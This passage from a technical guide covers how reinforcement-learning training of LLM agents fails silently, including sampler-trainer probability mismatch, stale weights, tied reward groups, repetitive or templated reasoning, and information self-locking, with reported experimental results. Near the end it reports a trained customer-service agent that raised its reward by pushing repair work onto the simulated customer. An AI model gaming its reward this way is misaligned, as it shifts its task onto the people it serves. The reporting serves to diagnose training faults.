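The sampler can also return the wrong probability. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM's version 1 engine did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a sampling temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. If the server returns 0.6 for the token it drew with probability 0.69, the trainer uses the wrong value even when the engines' arithmetic agrees.

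### What mismatch does to the update

The sampling-time probability in the importance ratio can come from either engine. In *recomputation*, the trainer computes the probabilities of the sampled tokens itself before it updates the weights. In *bypass*, it uses the probabilities that the sampler recorded.

Recomputation makes every ratio exactly 1 just after sampling, whatever the sampler's probabilities were. The trainer then treats the tokens as if it had drawn them itself, and this breaks the cancellation that makes a constant advantage harmless. In episode 4 of the repair task, the agent has opened the wrong file, so any edit gets an advantage of −1. Suppose it can write edit A or edit B, and the sampler gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the trainer gives them 0.5 each. Each time the agent writes A, the update pushes A's score by −0.5, and each time it writes B, by +0.5. The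 average push is

$$0.6\times(-0.5)+0.4\times 0.5=-0.1$$

If both engines gave 0.5, the average would be zero. Because their probabilities differ, training keeps lowering the probability of A, even though neither edit can succeed.

Bypass removes this bias by multiplying each push by its ratio, 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, which brings the average back to zero. But the ratios now differ from 1 before any learning, which uses up part of PPO's limit. In a successful episode, a token that starts with a ratio of 1.25 is already above a limit of 1.2 and contributes no gradient. The trainer also still improves its own version of the policy, even though the rewards come from episodes generated by the sampler's version.

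### Stale weights and weights that never arrive

Another cause of probability differences is a sampler that holds older weights than the trainer. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* describes how TRL's GRPO trainer sends the updated weights to the sampling engine at the end of each step. Axolotl's guide *vLLM Serving for GRPO Training* shows a configuration that copies them only every five steps, so some episodes come from weights several updates old.

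Copying the weights from the trainer to the sampler can also fail. According to vLLM (2026), training frameworks have implemented this copying ad hoc and duplicated each other's work. An answer in the forum thread *Actor weights don't seem to propagate from the Learner to the EnvRunner* describes a case in RLlib, a general reinforcement-learning library, where the trainer's weights changed but the sampler's did not. This is weak evidence about language-model training, but the same fault can occur wherever the sampler is a separate program.

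If the sampling engine never receives the trainer's updated weights, it keeps collecting episodes with the untrained model. The reward curve stays flat while the trainer's weights move further from the sampler's. If the trainer recomputes the sampled tokens' probabilities with its own weights, the ratios still start at 1 in every batch.

A team can tell these cases apart by comparing the sampler's recorded probabilities with those computed with the trainer's current weights. The illustrative numbers below show how the average gap in log-probability might develop with a copy scheduled every five steps.

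| Situation | Start of training | Just before the first copy | Just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical mismatch, frozen weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mismatch and stale weights | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mismatch, copy never arrives | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the last case, the gap keeps growing after the missed copy. A gap at the start can come from rounding or from a mismatched base model. Teams often train only an adapter, a small set of changes to a base model. If the server has loaded a different base model from the trainer, the probabilities will be wrong even if every copy of the adapter succeeds.

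### An engine with no mismatch

Measuring the harm from mismatch alone requires a run without it. The zero-mismatch study built *VeXact*, a sampling engine whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

The first experiments used REINFORCE with a single update per batch, which rules out stale data as an explanation. One of the models, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained on mathematics problems and validated on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The run that sampled with vLLM improved at first but began to decline after step 280.

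| Sampling engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A decline this large is visible on any dashboard, but the failure is silent until it begins. A team that stopped at step 280 would see a rising curve and a validation reward of 0.293, with no sign that the same model could reach 0.534 if the sampling and training engines matched.

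The second set of experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero, and there were no loss spikes as large as those with recomputation. Training with VeXact was also more stable on a second dataset, with a small Llama model, and with two other random seeds.

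Many teams watch the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The study estimated it from the importance ratio $r$ in two common ways:

$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_3=(r-1)-\log r$$

Both estimates rose with bypass, but with recomputation they stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. In recomputation, both probabilities in $r$ come from the trainer, so the estimates measure only how far the trainer's policy has moved. A KL estimate can reveal the mismatch only if one of its two probabilities comes from the sampler.

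The researchers suspected that bypass fails because improvements in the trainer's version of the policy don't carry over to the sampler's. To check this, they recalculated the probabilities of earlier answers after each update. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, none did. The 17.3% includes movements of any size, so many of them may have been no larger than rounding errors. The zero for VeXact is also surprising, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's.

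The comparison is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run. But all these runs used single-turn mathematics problems, without tools or text from an environment.

### Evidence from multi-turn runs

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools over several turns while reasoning. Each step used 64 prompts, with 16 episodes per prompt. Training was stable for a while in every run, but then the gradient exploded and the model collapsed. Standard fixes didn't help.

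Some runs used each batch for one update and others for four. The single-update runs failed too, so reusing old episodes can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues therefore examined the gap between the engines. The collapses alone don't prove that this gap caused them, because a bug or a badly chosen setting could also make gradients explode. The team has since revised its write-up, limiting each claim to the runs that support it and correcting several derivations and readings of the figures.

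There is also evidence that trouble first appears in the tokens an agent writes after tool output. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) split an agent's tokens into those written before and after tool output, and tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio in each group. The percentile grew steadily for tokens written after tool output, but stayed stable or fell for those written before it. The overall loss, reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are) showed no corresponding spikes. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

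Microsoft's ratio compares the current policy with a reference policy, so it measures how far training has moved the model and doesn't isolate differences between the engines. The experiments were small, and the model is unnamed. Still, the result is a reason to measure mismatch separately for tokens that follow tool output. Tool output often differs from anything the model would write itself. If this makes the model less certain what to write next, its tokens have lower probabilities, and the same rounding error then causes a larger change in their log-probabilities.

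A 95th percentile still misses differences that affect fewer than one token in 20. In the VeXact study's GRPO run with vLLM, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could be near 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. If the two engines choose different experts for one token in 10,000, the effect would show up only in the maximum or in a percentile above the 99.99th.

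### Why long episodes make it worse

Small differences accumulate because an episode's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two engines' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total error over the 300 tokens that the agent writes in the repair task has a standard deviation of 0.17. The engines' probabilities for the whole episode then typically differ by a factor of about 1.2. Over 30,000 tokens, the factor is about 5.6.

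In principle, the trainer could correct for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probabilities under the two engines. Li and Liu (2025) note that this correction is unbiased, but its variance can grow exponentially with episode length. With the same errors, the average squared weight is 1.03 for 300-token episodes and about 20 for 30,000-token episodes. A batch of 512 of the longer episodes would carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

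Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the trainer's estimate of an improvement can differ from the real one. The trainer evaluates a change in the policy in contexts that the sampler reached, but the changed policy would reach different contexts, and more so the longer the episode. For an episode of $T$ tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, they derive the bounds

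$$|\text{error}|\le \tfrac43\,T^{3/2}D_{\max},\qquad |\text{error}|\le 2T\sqrt{D_{\max}D_{\text{seq}}}$$

$D_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any token, and $D_{\text{seq}}$ is the divergence over the whole sequence. With $T=4{,}096$, $D_{\max}=10^{-4}$ and $D_{\text{seq}}=0.01$, these bounds are 35.0 and 8.2. The classical bound, which grows with $T^2$, is 1,677.

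The expected reward can't change by more than 1, so a bound of 8.2 on the error gives little assurance, and Li, Liu and colleagues seem generous in calling their bounds non-vacuous. The growth of the bounds with length is more informative. With the same $D_{\max}$, the first bound is 0.69 for the 300 tokens of the repair task and 693 for 30,000 tokens. Real errors may be far smaller than these worst cases, but a per-token mismatch that is acceptable for single answers isn't guaranteed to be acceptable for long agent episodes.

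### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies correct the update after the sampler has written its tokens, and others make the engines agree in the first place.

| Remedy | Fixes | Costs | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated token weights | Most of the bias from sampling with another engine | Some bias at extreme tokens | The gap between the trainer's policy and the sampler's |
| Masked token weights | Large updates from extreme tokens | No learning at those tokens | Smaller differences, and the rest of the affected episode |
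| Rejecting whole episodes | Updates from episodes with a large mismatch | Discarded rollouts, more of them long | Differences below the threshold |
| Replaying expert routing | Disagreement about experts | Storage and data transfer | Ordinary rounding differences |
| Exact-match engine | The entire numerical difference | Slower sampling | Stale weights |

Token-level correction weights each token by $w=\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$, its probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler, both computed with the model parameters that generated it. SWIFT's *training inference mismatch* describes truncation, which replaces $w$ with $\min(w,\tau)$, and masking, which sets $w$ to zero if it exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau=2$, both methods leave the weights of 0.83 and 1.25 in the edit example unchanged, and the bias disappears. A token with $w=20$ gets a weight of 2 under truncation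 and 0 under masking.

Some methods drop a token if $w$ is above $c$ or below $1/c$. PPO's clipping can't replace this check, because in a failed episode it keeps tokens with very high ratios.

**Rejecting whole episodes.** Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the trainer has to drop an entire episode if any token exceeds a threshold, because masking a token changes the gradient without reducing $D_{\max}$. But they define $D_{\max}$ over every context the policy might reach, so dropping sampled episodes doesn't reduce it either. The guarantee therefore appears to need more than the rejection rule provides. Their main text reports no training runs and leaves multi-turn tasks to future work.

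The VeXact study's experiments on single answers support rejection. Rejecting answers based on the engines' disagreement worked better than rejecting them based on the PPO ratio, which also reflects how far the policy has moved. Adding truncated token weights with $\tau=2$ brought the reward close to VeXact's.

The rejection threshold in that experiment was 0.001, and the paper's formula applies it to the sum of $K_3$ over all tokens. If the formula is taken literally, a single token with a ratio of 1.05 contributes 0.0012, which is enough to reject the answer. Almost no long agent episode would pass, so a team that adopts this threshold has to check whether its software sums or averages $K_3$ over the tokens.

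A threshold on the worst token also discards long episodes more often than short ones. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, the rule rejects 0.3% of episodes with 300 model-written tokens and 26% of those with 30,000. This biases the data towards short episodes, as discarding episodes with incomplete records does. A plot of the rejection rate by episode length would show this bias.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) criticises masking and clipping more generally, and warns that they can cause long runs to collapse. It finds that the size of the mismatch depends on the current weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. Lowering the learning rate is easy to try, but it slows learning if the mismatch wasn't the problem.

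Corrections can introduce bugs of their own. The TRL bug that Bajaj describes was in a correction of this general kind and affected only runs that used sequence-level importance ratios.

**Replaying expert routing.** With a method called R3, the sampler records which experts it used for each token and the trainer uses the same ones, as Wang (2026) explains in a personal write-up. For an agent, the record has to include observation tokens, because the trainer processes them too and their experts affect the calculations for every later token. With 48 layers and eight experts per token, a 131,000-token episode involves about 50 million expert choices. If the server reuses cached calculations from earlier turns, it also has to keep the expert choices made in them.

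Using the same number format in both engines removes one source of mismatch. LMSYS trained and sampled in FP8, which it says effectively eliminated the inconsistency due to quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits). *Defeating the Trainer-Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) examines an asynchronous trainer in which vLLM samples in BF16 while the training calculation may use another format. The VeXact study cites this work as one of two findings that FP16 makes training more stable than BF16. FP16 keeps eleven significant binary digits, compared with BF16's eight, but covers a much smaller range of values, so large numbers can overflow.

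Exact agreement is also possible outside VeXact. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run with Qwen3-1.7B in which vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan matched bit for bit. Fixing the order of every sum loses some of the speed that led teams to use a separate sampling engine. A sensible compromise is to run the exact engine briefly on a small version of the task and use the result to set thresholds for the faster engine. If the team later deploys the agent on an ordinary engine, the numerical difference returns, but it no longer affects training.

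### When the old probabilities are missing

Truncation and rejection need $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the trainer's probability with the weights that produced the token. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps writing episodes while the trainer updates the weights, so those weights may be gone when an episode arrives. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, explain why this matters by splitting the full ratio into two factors:

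$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

The mismatch and staleness factors need different limits. A mismatch is an error in either direction, so its limit should be symmetric and strict. PPO's limit on staleness depends on the sign of the advantage and has to be loose enough for the policy to learn.

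Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer would have given it 0.11 with the same weights, and the current weights give it 0.13. The mismatch ratio is 0.11/0.10 = 1.10 and the staleness ratio is 0.13/0.11 ≈ 1.18, so the token is within limits of 1.25 for mismatch and 1.2 for staleness. If the trainer no longer has the old weights and uses a later version that gives 0.128, the mismatch ratio becomes 1.28 and the staleness ratio 1.02. Their product is still 1.30, but the software now discards the token for exceeding the mismatch limit, even though most of the measured mismatch is staleness.

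Some software estimates $\pi_{\text{old}}$ by interpolating between the sampler's probability and the current one. Guan and colleagues prove that this can't separate the two effects. If the interpolation gives the sampler's log-probability a weight of $\alpha$, the full ratio $r$ splits into the factors $r^{1-\alpha}$ and $r^{\alpha}$. Both depend only on $r$, so limiting them separately only limits $r$. With $\alpha=0.5$, limiting the second factor to 1.2 is the same as limiting $r$ to 1.44.

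They describe three ways to obtain the exact value:

- Save a snapshot of every version of the weights and reload the right one. This takes memory and time, especially when one episode spans several versions.
- Run a second copy of the model that only computes old probabilities. It can work while the trainer continues, but it occupies hardware.
- Interrupt all unfinished episodes before each update and compute their probabilities while the old weights are still loaded. This avoids storing old weights but makes the samplers wait.

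Long agent episodes are the most expensive case for the first and third methods, because they are likely to span several updates. As a cheaper approximation, Guan and colleagues use a moving average of the trainer's weights as the reference:

$$\theta_{\text{ref},t}=\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref},t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\beta=0.9$, this average lags the current weights by about nine updates. Their revised version accounts for the delay of the data. According to the abstract of *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, exact recovery is a useful upper bound in experiments on agent benchmarks, while the moving average improves training speed and final performance with much less overhead. The reference is still an approximation, so a limit on the first factor will sometimes respond to stale weights. The sampler should store the version of the weights and the probability it used with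 every token, to make later diagnosis possible.

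## Batches that carry no learning signal and behaviour that degenerates

A batch can have correct tokens, probabilities and advantages and still carry no learning signal. If eight attempts at the same repair all fail, or all succeed, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. These *zero-variance groups* are common on tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

### How often a group ties

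Suppose the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the reward is 0 or 1, and the $G$ attempts in a group are independent. They all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{no gradient})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With $G=8$ and $p=0.1$, this is $0.1^8+0.9^8$, or 43%.

| Success rate | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
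| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Yu and colleagues measured that 73% of the questions in their training pool gave no gradient with four episodes per question. They used the formula to convert this to 64% for eight episodes. The conversion depends on how success rates vary across the questions, and any value between about 53% and 69% would fit the measurement. At 64%, about 41 of the 64 questions in each training step give no gradient, which wastes about 328 of the 512 episodes.

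The formula assumes that only correctness varies. Yu and colleagues also add a format score to the reward, so eight wrong answers can still receive different rewards. If seven have a format score of 1 and one has 0.8, dividing by the standard deviation gives the badly formatted answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, the same values GRPO would assign if seven answers were right and one wrong. Rewards can therefore vary without providing information about the task. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a metric for the share of prompts whose rewards vary, and a team that uses it should compute it for correctness alone, as Yu and colleagues do in the program that selects their questions.

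When every episode in a group gets the same reward, the group adds nothing to the reward gradient and its episodes are wasted. These ties don't bias the gradient if the baseline is leave-one-out and the average over all groups counts tied groups as zeros.

### Why the usual curves miss it

Two batches of 64 tasks can have the same mean reward of 0.5 but very different gradients. If the agent solves every task half the time, almost every group has a gradient. If it always solves 32 of the tasks and never solves the other 32, all the rewards within each group are equal and the reward gradient is exactly zero. To detect this, the trainer has to compute the standard deviation of the reward within each group, because the standard deviation over the whole batch is 0.5 in both cases.

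The GRPO loss starts at zero in every step, whatever the success rate. *ExTra* (2026) proves that in a tied group, where all rollouts get the same reward, the reward part of the loss stays at zero for any values of the weights. A loss near zero is therefore not a sign of convergence, because it also occurs when the agent has failed every task.

### When only the penalty remains

Many runs add a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting model, and some add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. Neither depends on the reward, so both still act on tied groups. If every group ties, the gradient is still nonzero. With a KL penalty alone, it points back towards the starting model, so training slowly undoes what the agent has learned.

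Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so after enough tied batches even a small penalty gradient can produce steps of nearly normal size.

The damage is limited on tasks the agent has mastered. As the penalty makes the policy worse, some attempts fail, so rewards within a group differ again and the reward gradient returns. On tasks the agent never solves, no reward gradient opposes the penalty. Because all tasks share the same weights, the penalty can also weaken skills that the agent needs elsewhere.

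### Getting more groups with a gradient

**Larger groups** tie less often. At a 10% success rate, going from eight attempts to 32 cuts the share of tied groups from 43% to 3%. But with a fixed budget of 128 episodes, it also cuts the number of tasks from 16 to four. The expected number of informative groups then falls from about nine to just under four, although each has a more accurate baseline.

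*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off by training small agents on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with the total number of episodes held constant. Success on the training puzzle stayed between 19.5% and 21.1% for all group sizes from one to 32 attempts per puzzle. On a version with unfamiliar symbols, success was 25.4% with four attempts per puzzle and 20.2% with 32. Each evaluation used 256 puzzles, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The result suggests that very large groups aren't worth the loss of puzzle variety, but it doesn't establish the best size.

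**Choosing tasks with a success rate near 50%** also helps avoid ties. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) argues that GRPO's gradient is largest at that rate. With $k$ successes in $G$ attempts, the positive advantages sum to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. For eight attempts, the sum is 4 with four successes and 2.65 with one. Since a single success still gives about two thirds of the maximum, avoiding ties matters more than hitting 50% exactly.

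Yu and colleagues sort their questions into four tiers, from single look-ups to comparisons, and adjust how often they sample each tier during training. Each question gets the value $2\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in its group. The value is 1 when half the answers are correct and 0 when all are correct or all are wrong. The software averages the values in each tier over recent steps and samples a tier with probability proportional to $e^{Q/0.4}$, where $Q$ is that average. A tier at 1 comes up about 12 times as often as a tier at 0. Because the software computes a value for each question before averaging, a tier rightly gets a 0 if the model always solves half of its questions and never solves the rest.

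They compared four schedules on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Schedule | Score |
|---|---|
| Hardest tier first | 64.9 |
| Uniform sampling | 66.4 |
| Easiest tier first | 70.7 |
| Adaptive | 71.4 |

Starting with easy questions achieved most of the gain. The adaptive schedule's further 0.7 points could easily be noise, and it did slightly worse than the easy-first schedule on two of the six benchmarks. The adaptive schedule reached uniform sampling's final accuracy in 38% of the steps, but it probably saved a smaller share of compute, because its episodes grew to about 7,400 reasoning tokens, compared with 4,200 under uniform sampling.

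Adaptive sampling can also hide broken tasks. If a scorer rejects every answer to a question, all the answers in each group get the same reward, and the schedule moves away from that type of question without anyone looking into the cause. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma suggests checking both the group variance and the code that extracts answers.

The case for avoiding hopeless tasks sometimes rests on weaker evidence. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model fails more problems whatever made it weak, so the correlation is poor evidence that the tied scores on those problems caused the weakness.

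**Dropping tied groups** is the most direct remedy. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), DAPO discards them after their episodes finish and draws new tasks until the batch is full. This doesn't change the average direction of the reward gradient, because tied groups contribute nothing to it. It makes each update larger and less noisy but requires more sampling. If 64% of groups tie, filling a batch with 64 untied groups takes about 178 groups, or 1,422 episodes instead of 512.

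Other methods try to avoid spending compute on those episodes. GRESO predicts ties from a task's earlier rewards, *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts before sampling, and *Selective Rollout* uses the state of partly finished episodes. Predictions based on old rewards can go out of date, so a method that relies on them may skip a task the agent has only just become able to solve.

Filtering also distorts the reward curve if the software logs only the groups it keeps. If the agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on every task, the mean reward in groups of eight that don't tie rises only from 0.50 to 0.82, because the filter removes groups in which every attempt succeeds. The curve should show the reward before filtering.

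A critic also avoids the problem, because its baseline doesn't come from the group. If it predicts 0.1 and all eight attempts fail, each gets an advantage of −0.1. Turn-level signals can also distinguish episodes with the same outcome. *TRCA* (2026) sets the episode-level advantage of a tied group to zero and relies on signals for individual steps. Both remedies depend on the accuracy of the critic or the step signals, because a tied group has no differences in outcome to offset their errors.

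### Agents that fall into repeated reasoning

Learning can also continue while the agent's behaviour narrows. RAGEN's main experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, on a choice between two gambles (Bandit), and on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in Bandit training, the agent gave varied reasons for its choices, but later it repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that once earned a reward, so the agent produces more of it and has less variety to learn from.

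They name three signs. The first is a fall in the standard deviation of the rewards. When they trained with PPO on FrozenLake, it dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. In Bandit, it reached its lowest point around step 70, before the average reward peaked at step 120. But in Sokoban the two fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. The second sign is entropy that rises quickly or moves erratically instead of declining steadily. The third is a spike in the size of the gradient, which usually came too late for the run to recover.

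A falling standard deviation in rewards is hard to interpret on its own because success can also cause it. The FrozenLake agent was performing almost perfectly when its rewards became uniform. With 0/1 rewards, a standard deviation near zero within groups is normal when the average reward is 0.98, but at an average of 0.6 it means that in almost every group all rollouts get the same reward and learning has stopped.

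Shorter reasoning is ambiguous too. In Sokoban, the average length of the agent's reasoning fell from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 steps. But an agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for the one that reasoned, so the lost text may not have been doing much. Wang and colleagues also found incoherent reasoning in episodes that earned high rewards. Rewards for the final outcome can't discourage this if the agent happens to choose the right actions anyway. (A rising reward can also come from reward leakage, and a sudden collapse from differences between the engines.)

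Their main remedy keeps only the tasks whose rewards vary most. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. Unlike dropping only the groups with tied rewards, this filter also discards groups with useful gradients, so it changes which tasks the agent learns.

### Varied wording that ignores the task

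The follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describes a kind of degeneration that entropy doesn't detect. Suppose the repair agent begins every turn with some version of "I will inspect the relevant code and make a minimal change". It may phrase this in a hundred ways, so its entropy is high, but none of the versions depends on the bug. They call this *template collapse* and explain it with a standard identity:

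$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$X$ is what the agent has read, and $Z$ is its reasoning. Entropy curves track $H(Z\mid X)$, which measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it can fall to zero while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

A matching test estimates how much the reasoning depends on the task. It computes the probability of a piece of reasoning under each task in the batch. Reasoning that depends on its task should be most probable under that task. With eight tasks, template reasoning, which is much the same whatever the task, matches the right one only about one time in eight. In the reported experiments, the matching score fell well before task performance did, while entropy remained high and almost all the outputs still had the required format.

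The test is useful, but an agent that copied the name of the faulty file into an otherwise empty template would score well. Across the reported runs, the best of these measures had a correlation of only +0.39 with success, though entropy did worse, at −0.11 to −0.14. In one experiment, contrary to the general pattern, training on only the best and worst episodes for each Sokoban puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

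Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute templated reasoning to weak reward gradients. When rewards hardly vary, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate the update, and both act the same way on every task. To test this, they divided Sokoban puzzles into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each. The agents trained on the two quarters with the most variance solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, and the others solved 10.7% and 11.0%. This is good evidence that agents learn little from low-variance tasks, but weaker evidence about why templates appear. The KL penalty pulls the agent towards its starting model, whose reasoning presumably does depend on the task, so the entropy bonus seems a more likely cause. Their gradient measurements combine the two terms, so they can't separate the effects.

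Their proof that low variance weakens the reward gradient also doesn't cover standard GRPO. The proof assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. This scales up small reward differences, so GRPO can amplify noise when the rewards in a group are nearly tied.

The filter ranks tasks by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance. The table lists peak success rates for a 3-billion-parameter model.

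| Task and method | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, PPO | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| FrozenLake, PPO | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 70.9% | 67.9% |

Filtering also cut the time per training step by 26–41% in a separate Sokoban test, because fewer groups entered the update. It helps least when rewards vary by chance. On FrozenLake, its advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the environment's behaviour was random, because high reward variance was no longer evidence that the agent's choices mattered. Wang, Gui and colleagues also warn that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration.

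### Two skills that hold each other back

An agent that has to gather information needs to ask useful questions and use the answers. Outcome rewards can fail to train either skill. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* calls this failure *information self-locking*. Its tasks include a medical quiz in which the agent questions a simulated patient, and a task in which the agent infers a user's preferences by offering pairs of items.

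A simple model shows how the lock works. Let $a$ be the chance that the agent asks an informative question and $u$ the chance that it uses the answer correctly. Let $b$ be its success rate without the answer, and suppose that using the answer adds 40 percentage points. Then

$$J=b+0.4\,a\,u,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=0.4\,u,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u}=0.4\,a,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b}=1$$

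If $a$ and $u$ are both 0.1, improving either skill raises the reward by only a tenth as much as it would if the other were perfect. An informative question raises the success rate by only four points, and only one episode in ten contains one. If $b$ is 0.40, it takes about 6,800 episodes for that four-point difference to reach twice its standard error. Better guessing from the initial information, however, has its full effect on the reward, which can rise from 0.40 to 0.60 through $b$ alone, with no improvement in the agent's questions.

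The policy gradient is correct in this example, but credit assignment is a problem because a single outcome reward credits each skill only to the extent that the agent already has the other. The paper's theorem similarly shows, in more general terms, that when both skills are weak, the most a training step can improve them is roughly proportional to their current levels.

To test the explanation, the researchers kept the agent's questions fixed and had a stronger model or a hand-written rule interpret the answers. Asking informative questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward, so the agent's poor use of the answers had obscured the value of its questions.

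Replacing every reply from the patient with "Unknown" cut the untrained agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 and the trained agent's from 61.00 to 55.50. Training therefore raised the score by about 20 points when replies were available and roughly halved the loss when they were not. The trained agent also stuck to its first judgement more often. Some of this could be legitimate, since an agent that gets more out of the initial description needs to ask less. But the measured informativeness of its questions had not improved.

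Sampling several episodes per task isn't enough to end the lock. The same behaviour occurred with GRPO and with GSPO, its variant that uses one importance ratio per sequence.

### Separate signals for asking and for using answers

The paper's remedy, AREW, marks individual steps as good or bad and shifts credit between them:

$$A_t\leftarrow A_t+\lambda u_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}+1/n_+&\text{good step}\\-1/n_-&\text{bad step}\\0&\text{unmarked}\end{cases}$$

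Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad steps in the episode. A question counts as good if the reply contains new evidence. To judge how the agent uses replies, the software prompts it after each one for its confidence in each candidate solution, and checks whether its confidence in the right one rose.

In a failed episode with an advantage of −1, two informative questions and three useless ones, setting $\lambda=0.6$ gives each informative question −0.7 and each useless one −1.2. The adjustments, +0.3 and −0.2 per question, sum to zero over the episode, and every step keeps its share of the outcome. The progress-based credit that failed in the retail experiment by Zhou and colleagues instead removed the credit from all other turns. With GRPO, the same zero-sum adjustment also provides a gradient when all episodes in a group fail.

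The gains over PPO with outcome rewards were large on some tasks. The entries are scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. FloDial is a set of troubleshooting dialogues.

| Task | Outcome only | Signal for asking | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical quiz | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

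When results from a Llama model are included, using both signals beat using only the signal for asking in 11 of 14 comparisons. This fits the explanation that the two skills depend on each other.

The size of the gains is less certain. To test robustness on the preference task, the researchers randomly flipped some of the good and bad marks. The score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% flipped, then rose to 65.0 with 20%. With 50% flipped, the marks carry no information, yet the agent still scored 30.3, compared with 18.3 without AREW. Variation between training runs may therefore account for 10 or 20 points.

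Someone must also decide what counts as progress for these signals. An agent can elicit new facts that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and checking its confidence requires the right answer during training. In customer service, the signals were instead failed tool calls and the benchmark's own progress indicators. With PPO alone, a 14-billion-parameter agent had learned to have the simulated customer carry out more of the repairs, and it used its own tools less. The reward rose at first because this solved some of the tasks. After 70 steps, the average reward was 0.20 with PPO alone and 0.50 with AREW, and the AREW agent used its own tools more.

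## Finding the fault: tests before a run, monitoring during it and diagnosis afterwards

Most of the faults described so far leave the reward curve looking normal, so a team has to search for them. The best time to search is before the run, when a few minutes of testing on a small model can expose a fault that might otherwise go unnoticed through weeks of training.

### Tests with known answers

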